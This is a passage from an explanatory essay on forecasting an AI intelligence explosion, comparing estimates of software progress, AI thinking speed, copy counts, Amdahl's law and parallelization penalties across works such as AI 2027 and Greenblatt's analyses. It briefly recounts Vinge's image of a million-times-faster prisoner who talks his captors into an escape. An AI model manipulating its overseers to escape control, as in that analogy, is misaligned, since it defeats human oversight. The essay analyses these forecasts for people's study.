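The results are rounded up. Multiplying exactly gives about 15 million copies at 190 times human speed, or 2.8 billion workers.

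In this mix, a millionfold increase in effective compute produces only about 4,000 times as much labor, because the rest goes into quality. Converting the same six tenfold steps entirely into headcount would turn the original million researchers into a trillion, 250 times Greenblatt's figure, with none of them any better than before. A company could also put the whole increase into quality and keep the workforce at a million. Greenblatt expected some growth in copies because some work benefits from more workers and a company in a hurry would favor smaller models, which take less time to train.

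Estimates of an AI's quality depend on the unit. A 20-fold improvement in rank is like going from the 1,000th best engineer to the 50th. To extend the ranking beyond the best human, Greenblatt imagines choosing the best person from many copies of Earth. After six steps, an AI would match the best person from a million Earths in most research fields. In a field of 2 million people, that is about 7 standard deviations above the median. If each step adds 1.2 standard deviations instead, the AI ends up at about 11. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends somewhere between 7 and 9 standard deviations above the median.

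He prefers standard deviations, though the evidence for 1.2 standard deviations per step is thin. On exams such as the LSAT, GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparisons of brain size with IQ would give between 2 and 6 per step.

### Falling prices and the size of the gap

Epoch AI's estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year dates from September 2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of math, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and the decline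 slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The figure of 13 is based on prices, so it includes cheaper chips and any change in profit margins as well as software efficiency. It therefore shouldn't be used as the growth of software efficiency in the formula for effective compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year on its benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at models that any company can download and run, which leaves little room for profit, and divided out the falling price of chips. This left about threefold a year for software.

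The price is also for running a model, whereas the gap concerns training one. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers and sell it cheaply, but it has to train the large model first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks was rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance fell.

Even the price trend depends on the unit. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. It found no continuing fall in the price per completed task, because newer models use more tokens.

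The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to a gap stated in FLOP. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Fivefold growth for four years would bring that to about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> in 2026. To place this run on Davidson's scale, a forecaster has to multiply it by six years of software gains since 2020. The last column below adds current growth in spending and chip performance to each software rate:

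| Software gain per year | Where the rate comes from | 2026 run, in 2020 FLOP | Tenfold steps left to 10<sup>36</sup> | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Davidson's assumption | 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 3-fold | Running costs, without chips or margins (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 6-fold | Training compute (Ho and colleagues) | 9 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 4.1 | 2.7 |
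| 13-fold | Price of running a model (Roodman and Bye) | 9 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The rate of software progress determines both how far AI has come since 2020 and how fast it covers the remaining distance. At sixfold a year, the best AI of 2026 is just short of Davidson's 20% mark. At 13-fold, it is halfway across the gap, but that row counts cheaper chips twice and treats running costs as training costs.

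Only the sixfold rate estimates the quantity the formula needs, and its range is wider than the range the table covers. With no software gain, human-level AI would be about 12 years away. At 50-fold a year, AI would already have passed 10<sup>36</sup>, so either that rate is too high or human-level AI takes more computation than Davidson's best guess.

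## Measuring how fast a single AI works

Greenblatt projected that each AI copy would work at 50 to 200 times human speed. Older writing on takeoff used much larger multiples, often in the millions, because it started from the speed of computer hardware rather than the time an AI takes to finish a piece of work.

### Where the speed argument comes from

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than their captors. Vinge argued that after a few years of thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape. At that ratio, two years of the prisoner's thinking take about a minute of the captors' time.

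Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs faster but is no cleverer. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years of experience.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) applied the idea to AIs that do research to speed up the computers they run on. Suppose each doubling of computing speed takes two years of the researchers' own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

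This works only if the researchers themselves speed up. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that much faster computers would help Intel's human engineers double chip performance in perhaps 17 months instead of 18, because computing speed isn't what limits their research. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) notes that people developed farming, science and computers without being able to speed up their own neurons, while an AI could in effect speed up its own.

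The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "speed superintelligence", which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, defines as a mind that does what a human does, but faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the fall would seem to it to last several hours, though for a one-meter drop the figure is closer to an hour and a quarter. It could order a replacement before the cup landed, but delivery would take as long as usual.

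### Clock speed and thinking speed

The largest multiples come from comparing chips with neurons. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, so Bostrom described computer components as ten million times faster.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more cautious version of the comparison. It assumes that a neuron fires 100 times a second and a transistor switches a billion times a second, then supposes that imitating one firing takes a thousand switches in a row. The transistor would still be 10,000 times faster. The site uses this figure to illustrate what physics allows for circuits built for the purpose, not to make a prediction about any particular AI.

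In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the forecaster Ege Erdil replied that a clock tick is far too short for a chip to do anything useful. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from even the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

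A large model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in order, so each token takes at least 200 multiplications, or 20 milliseconds. The model needs each token before it can start on the next, so it can write at most 50 tokens a second in sequence. In 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times and a neuron can fire four times. The sequential steps needed for each token therefore use up most of the chip's ten-million-fold speed advantage over neurons.

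The limit of 50 assumes that the company wants to use its chips efficiently. If each multiplication took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. A chip engineer commenting on Erdil's post estimated that circuits dedicated to every connection in a model could run it about a million times faster than a brain. This would take over 2,000 times as much hardware as companies were using to run a copy of GPT-4. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower systems that share hardware among many users earn far more from the same amount of silicon.

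Erdil thought throughput, the total amount of computation per second, was a more sensible measure than clock speed. If each brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s. If the world's AIs did far more than that, he wrote, there would be a good case that they had come to think faster than us in an important sense.

Throughput is the better measure of how much work AIs do in total, although this comparison is at least as uncertain as the brain figure it relies on. To estimate how soon a chain of dependent steps will finish, a forecaster needs the sequential speed of one copy. A million copies writing 50 tokens a second produce 50 million tokens a second together, but a single line of reasoning of a million tokens still takes about five and a half hours.

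### From tokens per second to a speed multiple

The usual calculation turns tokens into words and divides by a human rate:

speed multiple = tokens per second × words per token ÷ human words per second.

A token is about three-quarters of a word, so a copy that writes 480 tokens a second writes 360 words a second. Epoch AI puts human thinking speed at 380 words a minute, or 6.3 a second, which makes the copy 57 times as fast as a person.

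The best-known multiple of this kind comes from *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast accompanies. Its computing supplement, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), projects that AIs will run at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second, by the end of 2027. This implies that a human thinks at 10 words a second. Using Epoch AI's figure for human speed, the same AI would be 79 times as fast as a person. It would be 500 times as fast as a fast typist, who types about one word a second.

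| Speed of one copy | Against 10 words a second | Against 380 words a minute | Against typing at 1 word a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second (Erdil's limit) | 4 | 6 | 38 |
| 430 tokens a second (Dean's table for late 2027) | 32 | 51 | 320 |
| 480 tokens a second | 36 | 57 | 360 |
| 500 words a second (Dean's summary for late 2027) | 50 | 79 | 500 |

Two of these rows describe the same AIs at the same date. Dean's summary lists their speed as 500 words a second, while the detailed table lists 430 tokens a second, or about 320 words. Confusing words with tokens changes a speed multiple by a third, and the choice of which human to compare against changes it by much more.

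Erdil compared computation, estimating that a brain has enough of it to run a model of early 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which such models thought faster than people. The first row uses a different measure, by which they think four to six times as fast as people.

Comparing word rates also assumes that a word from an AI accomplishes as much as a word of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person's thinking would take. If that held for the copy that writes 480 tokens a second, it would finish such tasks only 1.7 to 19 times as fast as a person, not 57 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiple avoids this problem by comparing how long a task takes. But it is harder to forecast, because nobody can calculate it from the chips alone.

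### Trading speed for copies

A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies of an AI model or fewer fast ones. Dean calculates both extremes for 1,000 chips of a kind an AI company might design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip. Setting some memory aside for other purposes leaves each chip with 11 terabytes for the copies' stored text, enough for 440 copies. To write one token for each copy, the chip has to read the model and all the stored text, about 16 terabytes in total, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

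To get fast copies, the company spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. Together, the chips read 7,200 terabytes a second, and they need to read only 5.3 terabytes for each token. Each copy then writes about 1,350 tokens a second, if the connections between the chips can keep up.

| Use of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens a second, per copy | Speed against 10 words a second | Tokens a second, all copies |
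|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 3.4 | 20 million |
| Fastest copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 101 | 1.35 million |

Making the copies 30 times faster cuts their number by a factor of 440, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. Output falls because each reading of the model's parameters serves only ten of the faster copies, compared with 440 of the slower ones.

Whether the extra speed justifies the lower total output depends on the work. A fast copy finishes a chain of reasoning 1.35 million tokens long in 17 minutes, while a slow copy takes more than eight hours. But if the company has 440,000 separate problems of that length, the slow copies finish them all in that same time, and the fast copies need five days.

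*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, except when the group's members know different things, because it can do the group's separate jobs one after another. Someone working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once might be only slightly quicker than one. This argument is good when extra speed costs the same as extra workers. On Dean's chips, speed costs much more, so a company would pay for it only where the work has to be done in order.

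Dean expects the leading company to choose a balance between the extremes. The summary projects about a million copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of the company's computing power. The table for the same quarter lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The summary's figures imply about 2.6 times as many words a second in total as the table's. Either way, the forecast relies on software progress as well as chips. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the number of chips assigned to this work rises 2.5-fold, and the average model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable. If the model didn't shrink, the company would have to run fewer copies, run them more slowly, or both.

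In 2028, Dean expects companies to shift somewhat toward speed, because each additional copy will add less.

### Amdahl's law

Thinking faster shortens only some parts of a research project. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share *s* of it can't be sped up. The rest, 1 − *s*, goes *k* times faster and so takes (1 − *s*)/*k*. The project now takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, so

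overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If a fraction *s* = 20% of the calendar time is fixed and an AI does the rest *k* = 57 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/57 = 0.214 of its original time, a speedup of about 4.7. As *k* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/*s* = 5, so even Vinge's million-fold speed would not make the project more than five times as fast.

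| Share of time that can't be sped up | Thinking 50 times faster | 57 times faster | 79 times faster | Any speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | under 5 |
| 5% | 14 | 15 | 16 | under 20 |
| 1% | 34 | 37 | 44 | under 100 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 54 | 73 | under 1,000 |

When a fifth of the time a task takes can't be shortened, the overall speedup is nearly the same whether the forecaster calls the AI 50 or 79 times as fast as a person. The choice of human baseline makes a real difference only when almost all of the work can be sped up.

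The law also changes Yudkowsky's series of doublings. Suppose that six months of the first two-year doubling go to building a factory, which takes the same time however fast the researchers think. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 months and so on, and never less than six. Computing speed still grows very quickly, but it no longer becomes infinite at the end of year four.

### The dispute over AI 2027

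*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Steve Newman, 2025) applied this reasoning to *AI 2027*. The scenario's forecasts estimate how long each stage of progress would take with human researchers and no growth in computing power, then divide by a progress multiplier. Before this division, the median times are 3.4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 years from there to a superintelligent AI researcher, and 95 years from there to an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The multipliers at the start of these stages are 5, 25 and 250, and the last AI would have a multiplier of 2,000.

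Dividing each stage by its starting multiplier turns 117 years into about 1.8. If 5% of the work couldn't speed up, no multiplier could exceed 20, and the same stages would take at least 6.4 years. A multiplier of 2,000 would require the share that couldn't speed up to be at most 0.05%. Newman doubted that the share could be that small for work as varied as AI research, which includes cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs as well as running experiments.

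*AI 2027* had anticipated the objection with the example of an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but poor at carrying them out. Even if carrying them out took half of the researchers' time and got no faster, progress could more than double, because each experiment would teach the researchers more. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but choosing better experiments reduces the work needed. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AIs would probably acquire long after they learned to carry experiments out, and that good choices wouldn't get around every bottleneck.

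Greenblatt made a different argument against the objection in the comments on Newman's post. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. Pure mathematics needs almost nothing except thought, so he expected it to advance more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but the copies could do all of them.

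Newman then gave an example with 200 research activities. AI helps enormously with most of them but not at all with ten, which together make up 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. Greenblatt answered that *AI 2027*'s superhuman researcher is by definition at least as good as the best person at every research activity, and works 30 times faster. It would do those ten activities 30 times faster even if extra copies were no help with them, so the limit on how much faster progress could be would rise from 100 times to 3,000.

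This persuaded Newman to withdraw his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, as he explained in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, while the forecast meant an AI that could do everything involved in improving AI models. But such an AI is harder to build, so Newman thought he might now expect the milestones to arrive later. Greenblatt thought the scenario's multipliers were too high and expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

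Greenblatt's reply is correct for steps that consist of thinking. Other steps take as long as before. The most important are experiments and training runs on a limited supply of chips, which Greenblatt considered the real constraint. Work by people outside the research team doesn't speed up either. If a company hires doctors to grade a model's medical answers and they take a week, a copy thinking at 57 times human speed waits for what would feel to a person like more than a year. It can do other work in the meantime, so the delay matters only if the next step depends on the grades. Greenblatt thought AI companies would eventually manage without data from people. Lifland preferred to treat data collection separately from the progress multiplier, so a multiplier of 25 doesn't necessarily mean the data will arrive 25 times sooner.

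Buying chips, building data centers and connecting them to power also take calendar time. Those delays don't affect a software intelligence explosion, but they would slow a takeoff that needed more hardware.

The reply also doesn't cover the period before AIs can do every part of the research. Until then, AIs may be bad at some activities, and running them faster only produces bad work sooner. Newman's example was many very fast AIs that choose experiments poorly. A company with such AIs would still have to wait for people to choose the experiments at human speed.

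## Adding copies and speed into a total of human labor

Once forecasters have a number of copies and a speed for each, they often multiply the two to get the hours of human work the copies do together:

human labor hours = copies × speed multiple × hours each copy runs.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) bases its argument on such a total, an "effective R&D workforce" that grows as AIs get better and faster at research.

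### The AI 2027 workforce

By October 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking at 57 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 18.8 million people, or about 1.6 million person-years of research per month.

A person-year in this calculation is a year of thinking without a break. The month has about 730 hours, so at 57 times human speed the copies do 13.7 billion hours of human thinking. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the copies' output that month is equal to 6.9 million working years. One reader of the scenario accounted for the difference in hours by assuming that the copies work five times as many hours as people, and estimated that they could take over about 90 million jobs if they could do any kind of work.

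That adjustment counts the longer hours twice if the speed multiple already includes them. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses similar figures, 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed, but Greenblatt, its main author, includes in the 50 a factor of three for working around the clock. Hour for hour, those copies are at most 17 times as fast as a person. Multiplying the 50 by their longer hours would wrongly triple the total.

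### Byrnes's question

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned the size of the total in an online exchange with one of the scenario's authors. The total for October alone is 1.6 million person-years of work, which would take a team of 100 people about 16,000 years. Byrnes took the scenario to mean that 100 top researchers might need tens of thousands of years to develop superintelligence, and asked what they would be doing all that time.

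The author replied that the answer depends on how much is lost by splitting the work among so many researchers. The company has 3,300 times as many copies as Byrnes's team has people. If the larger number of workers helps only as much as making the 100 people 50 times faster, October's work would take those 100 people 50 × 57 ÷ 12, or about 240 years. The author expected much of the labor to go into choosing experiments carefully and interpreting them quickly, because computing power would be scarce. The rest would go into more conceptual research, much of which would lead nowhere.

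Byrnes's reading also assumes that a company needs all the labor it has. A company with 330,000 copies will probably use them all, even if the last 300,000 add little. *AI 2027* estimated the difficulty of the research separately. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* gives those estimates for the last two stages as 19 and 95 years at the pace of human researchers, which comes to 114,000 person-years for a company with 1,000 researchers. The October workforce would supply that in just over two days. After dividing by its progress multipliers, *AI 2027* expected the two stages to take months, so it clearly didn't treat an hour of labor from one of 330,000 copies as equal to an hour from one of 1,000 people.

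Byrnes still disagreed about the amount of research needed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that it will take 0 to 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results of a new kind of AI to superintelligence, and contrasts this with the "millions of person-years" in *AI 2027*. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that today's language models lack. His main evidence is that humans learned to do science and build rockets with brains that evolved for life on the savannah. He expects little work to remain once researchers find that core.

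The scenario's author argued that companies already put hundreds or perhaps a few thousand person-years into leading AIs each year, and that the gap between useful AI and superintelligence is probably larger than one year of current progress. The author guessed that closing the gap would take at least thousands of person-years, after allowing for diminishing returns and the inefficiency of splitting up work.

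October's 1.6 million person-years are about 50,000 times Byrnes's upper figure of 30. The author converted them into the work of a 100-person team, which reduced them to about 24,000, still 800 times Byrnes's figure. So the unit explains part of the disagreement, but most of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence will come from language models or from something that takes far less work to improve.

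### The parallelization penalty

Economists had to deal with the cost of splitting up research long before AI. In growth models that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, doubling the number of researchers can produce less than twice as many new ideas, because researchers duplicate each other's work. This is the origin of the "stepping on toes" effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a model of this type:

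growth rate of technology = α × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>.

*S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves, and λ is the parallelization penalty, which is harsher when λ is lower. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. At 0.75, the value the paper uses, doubling them makes progress 1.68 times as fast, and at 0.4 only 1.32 times as fast.

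We can learn little about λ by itself from history, because if each researcher contributes less to growth than before, the cause could be duplication or harder ideas. The paper starts from an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found a β of 3.1 by assuming no duplication (a λ of 1). When it lowers λ to 0.75, it also lowers β to 2.4, almost in proportion, because steady long-run growth depends on the ratio of the two. Which pair is used matters little while the number of researchers grows gradually. But if the number suddenly rises 330-fold, research effort rises 330-fold with a λ of 1 and only 77-fold with a λ of 0.75.

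### Two places to put the exponent

A researcher who works faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work by doing so. That suggests applying the penalty only to the number of copies:

research effort = speed × copies<sup>λ</sup>.

But a forecaster who has already multiplied copies by speed to get "effective workers" will find it natural to apply the penalty to the product:

research effort = (speed × copies)<sup>λ</sup>.

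Suppose we compare the October 2027 workforce with 1,000 human researchers and set λ to 0.4. There are 330 times as many copies as people. In the first formula, 330<sup>0.4</sup> is about 10.2, and multiplying by the speed of 57 gives 580 times the research effort. In the second, the unpenalized ratio is 18,810, and 18,810<sup>0.4</sup> is about 51. The results differ by a factor of 11 even though both formulas use the same copies, speed and λ.

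| λ | Penalty on copies only | Penalty on copies and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 18,810 | 18,810 |
| 0.75 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| 0.55 | 1,400 | 220 |
| 0.4 | 580 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 180 | 7 |

The scenario's author did not apply the penalty to the 57 when replying to Byrnes, so the reply used the first formula. Equating a 3,300-fold increase in researchers with a 50-fold speedup implies a λ of about 0.48.

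Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used the second approach, raising all of the research input to the power λ. One commenter objected with an example in which AI takes over coding, which fills half of the research cycle, so the same researchers work twice as fast. The commenter argued that there should be no parallelization penalty because nobody new is working in parallel. Yet with a λ of 0.4, the model would count the doubling as only a 1.32-fold increase in effort.

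The objection is sound, because the number of people who could get in each other's way hasn't changed.

When a reviewer suggested that the penalty in Davidson's model was too mild, Davidson replied that a harsher penalty could make AI more useful, because a company could run fewer copies at much higher speed. This is true under the first formula, but under the second only the product of copies and speed counts, so trading copies for speed gains nothing.

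Dean's example of 1,000 chips shows that this choice can change which option produces more research effort. The chips can run 440,000 copies at 3.4 times human speed or 1,000 copies at 101 times. With a λ of 0.4 and the penalty on copies only, the fast copies produce 2.6 times as much research effort as the slow ones, even though they write far fewer tokens in total. The two options break even at a λ of about 0.56. With a λ of 0.4 and the penalty on both copies and speed, the slow copies produce 2.9 times as much as the fast ones.

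Some models apply the exponent to a third quantity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) first combines labor with the computing power used for research, then applies λ to the result. Its λ therefore reduces the benefit of extra experiments as well as extra workers. A value of λ from one model can't be used unchanged in another that applies λ to a different quantity.

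### The argument over λ

Another forecaster proposed 0.4 as a median for λ and mentioned possible evidence for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt tested both numbers by converting headcount into speed and found them implausible. At 0.4, 1,000 average researchers get as much done as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, and at 0.2 they only match one working four times as fast.

But a λ of 0.4 also means that 1,000 researchers get as much done as 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which Greenblatt thought fairly reasonable. He settled on a median of about 0.55 for changes of the size forecasters usually consider, though he also found 0.4 plausible. At 0.55, the 100 researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to match the 1,000.

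His two reactions make sense together if the penalty gets harsher as a team grows. The first few colleagues can divide up the obvious jobs, but the thousandth is more likely to repeat someone else's work. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt's assumptions roughly amount to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Applying those values to the October 2027 workforce, and extending the second one to 330,000 copies, gives about 570 times the effort of 1,000 people. A constant 0.4 gives a similar 580, but it would undervalue growth in a small team and overvalue it in a very large one. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues against assuming that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion.

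Greenblatt also suspected that he and the other forecaster meant different things by λ. His λ measured how much worse parallel work is than serial work, whereas the other forecaster's might also cover shortages of computing power for experiments. If it does, a forecaster who uses the low figure and then deducts separately for scarce computing power will count the same shortage twice.

There is little evidence for any particular value for the penalty. Greenblatt called 0.4 about the harshest he had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering. One commenter worried that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of coordinating them would grow faster than their number. Another suggested simulating research as a network of steps that depend on each other, to see how much a wide network gains from more workers and a deep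 one from faster workers. Greenblatt doubted that this would add much beyond what could be learned from how AI companies already divide their research.

The parallelization penalty may also differ between AI copies and people. Davidson pointed out that when spending on a field rises, salaries rise too, so the number of researchers grows less than the spending does. New researchers may also be less able than existing ones. Both effects can look like a parallelization penalty in data on human research, and neither applies to identical copies of an AI. But identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same idea. In the company comparison, Greenblatt assumes that AI developers have solved this problem.

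### Measurements of AI teams

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the lack of variety can be severe. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, borrowed a formula from survey statistics that converts *N* agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective team size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree. If ρ is 0, every agent counts in full. If it is 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 2.

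In one study, teams of up to 30 small language models answered multiple-choice questions and math problems. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the others' answers. Measured by the variety of their answers, even large teams were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent agents on the multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on the math problems. When the agents revised their math answers without seeing relevant work from others, 30 of them were equivalent to about six independent agents. Mixing different models raised the limit on a team's equivalent size, but changing how the agents communicated did not.

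A low effective team size doesn't prove that the extra agents were useless, because the agents may have agreed on the right answer. But experiments that measured accuracy also found limits. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) had identical agents vote on answers and found that the gain from each additional agent quickly fell toward zero. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), the accuracy of debating agents rose up to four agents and then fell. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar rise and fall, with token use that grew with the square of the number of agents. Doubling the team in such a system takes four times as many tokens, so a headcount based on the tokens one agent uses when working alone would be too high.

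A short exam question leaves little work to divide among agents. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, tested longer tasks, including a search of software documentation for 20 planted contradictions. Their agents post finished work to a shared store and search it for what they need. Each search returns only a few results, so no agent has to read everything the group writes, and work that other agents have built on ranks higher.

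Taking the logarithm of the improvement in score and dividing it by the logarithm of the number of agents gives a rough equivalent of λ:

| Task | Model | Agents | Score with one agent | Score with the full team | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictions, harder set | Claude-5-Sonnet | 8 | 10.6% | 57.5% | 0.81 |
| Finding contradictions, easier set | Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 4.1% | 29.4% | 0.71 |
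| Proving theorems | Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 24.0% | 56.0% | 0.31 |
| Answering questions from web documents | Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 38.1% | 65.3% | 0.19 |

The low exponents partly reflect the scoring. A team that starts at 38.1% can't improve more than 2.6-fold, so even a perfect score on the web questions would have given an exponent of only 0.35. The contradiction task comes closer to measuring output, because its score counts separate discoveries. It is also unusually easy to split up, since agents can search different documents.

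How the agents worked together also made a large difference. On the easier contradiction set, teams whose agents all read the group's full output never scored above 7%, regardless of size. On a test of fixing real software bugs, four agents using the shared store matched eight working separately and used about half the tokens. An agent-hour in one system can therefore produce as much as two in another running the same model.

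Qi and colleagues report gains with up to 128 agents. No experiment here comes near 330,000, and none covers months of AI research, where one team's results change what the others should try next. The measurements are better evidence that λ varies with the task and how the team is organized than for any single value of λ.

### The 880,000 agent-hours spent on Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, the total is 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 440 years, but it would be wrong to say the agents did 440 years of human work.

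Like OpenAI's agent-workdays, agent-hours measure only running time, so the calculation leaves out the speed multiple. If each agent did ten hours of human work per hour, the total would be 4,400 work-years. If nine-tenths of the agents repeated what others had already tried, only a tenth of either total would be new work. We can't tell which correction is larger from the number of agents and their running time.

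The total also doesn't show how the work was arranged. One mathematician working for 440 years, 440 working for a year, and 10,000 working for 88 hours each would all put in the same number of hours. Each of the 10,000 would have only about two weeks of full-time work, which might not be long enough to develop a difficult idea. At 57 times human speed, each agent could have followed a single line of thought for the equivalent of 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, in those 88 hours.

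A true figure in human labor hours would require estimating how long people would have taken to find the same proof. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without solving it, so there was no human solution time to use as a reference.

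## Allowing for the computing power that experiments need

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed little besides thought and a way to check a proof, but AI research also needs experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes chips. Forethought lists this need for chips as one of two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, because a fixed stock of them limits how many experiments a company can run at once.

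Suppose a company's chips can run 30 experiments a month, and its ten researchers think of about 30 worth running. Replacing them with the equivalent of 9,000 researchers multiplies the labor hours by 900, but the chips can still run only 30 experiments. The extra labor helps because the researchers can propose 27,000 experiments and run the 30 most promising, find mistakes before an experiment starts, and stop one that is clearly failing. But the company probably won't learn 900 times as much from those 30 experiments. Amdahl's law would treat the experiments as time that can't be shortened, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how far extra thought makes up for scarce chips.

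### A formula for labor and computing power

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

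*K* is the computing power available for research, *L* is labor, and γ is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing per worker.

When σ is above 1, labor can replace computing power, so research effort keeps growing as the company adds labor, even if its computing power stays fixed. Effort eventually grows almost in proportion to labor. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>, and each doubling of labor raises effort by the same percentage, which is less than 100%.

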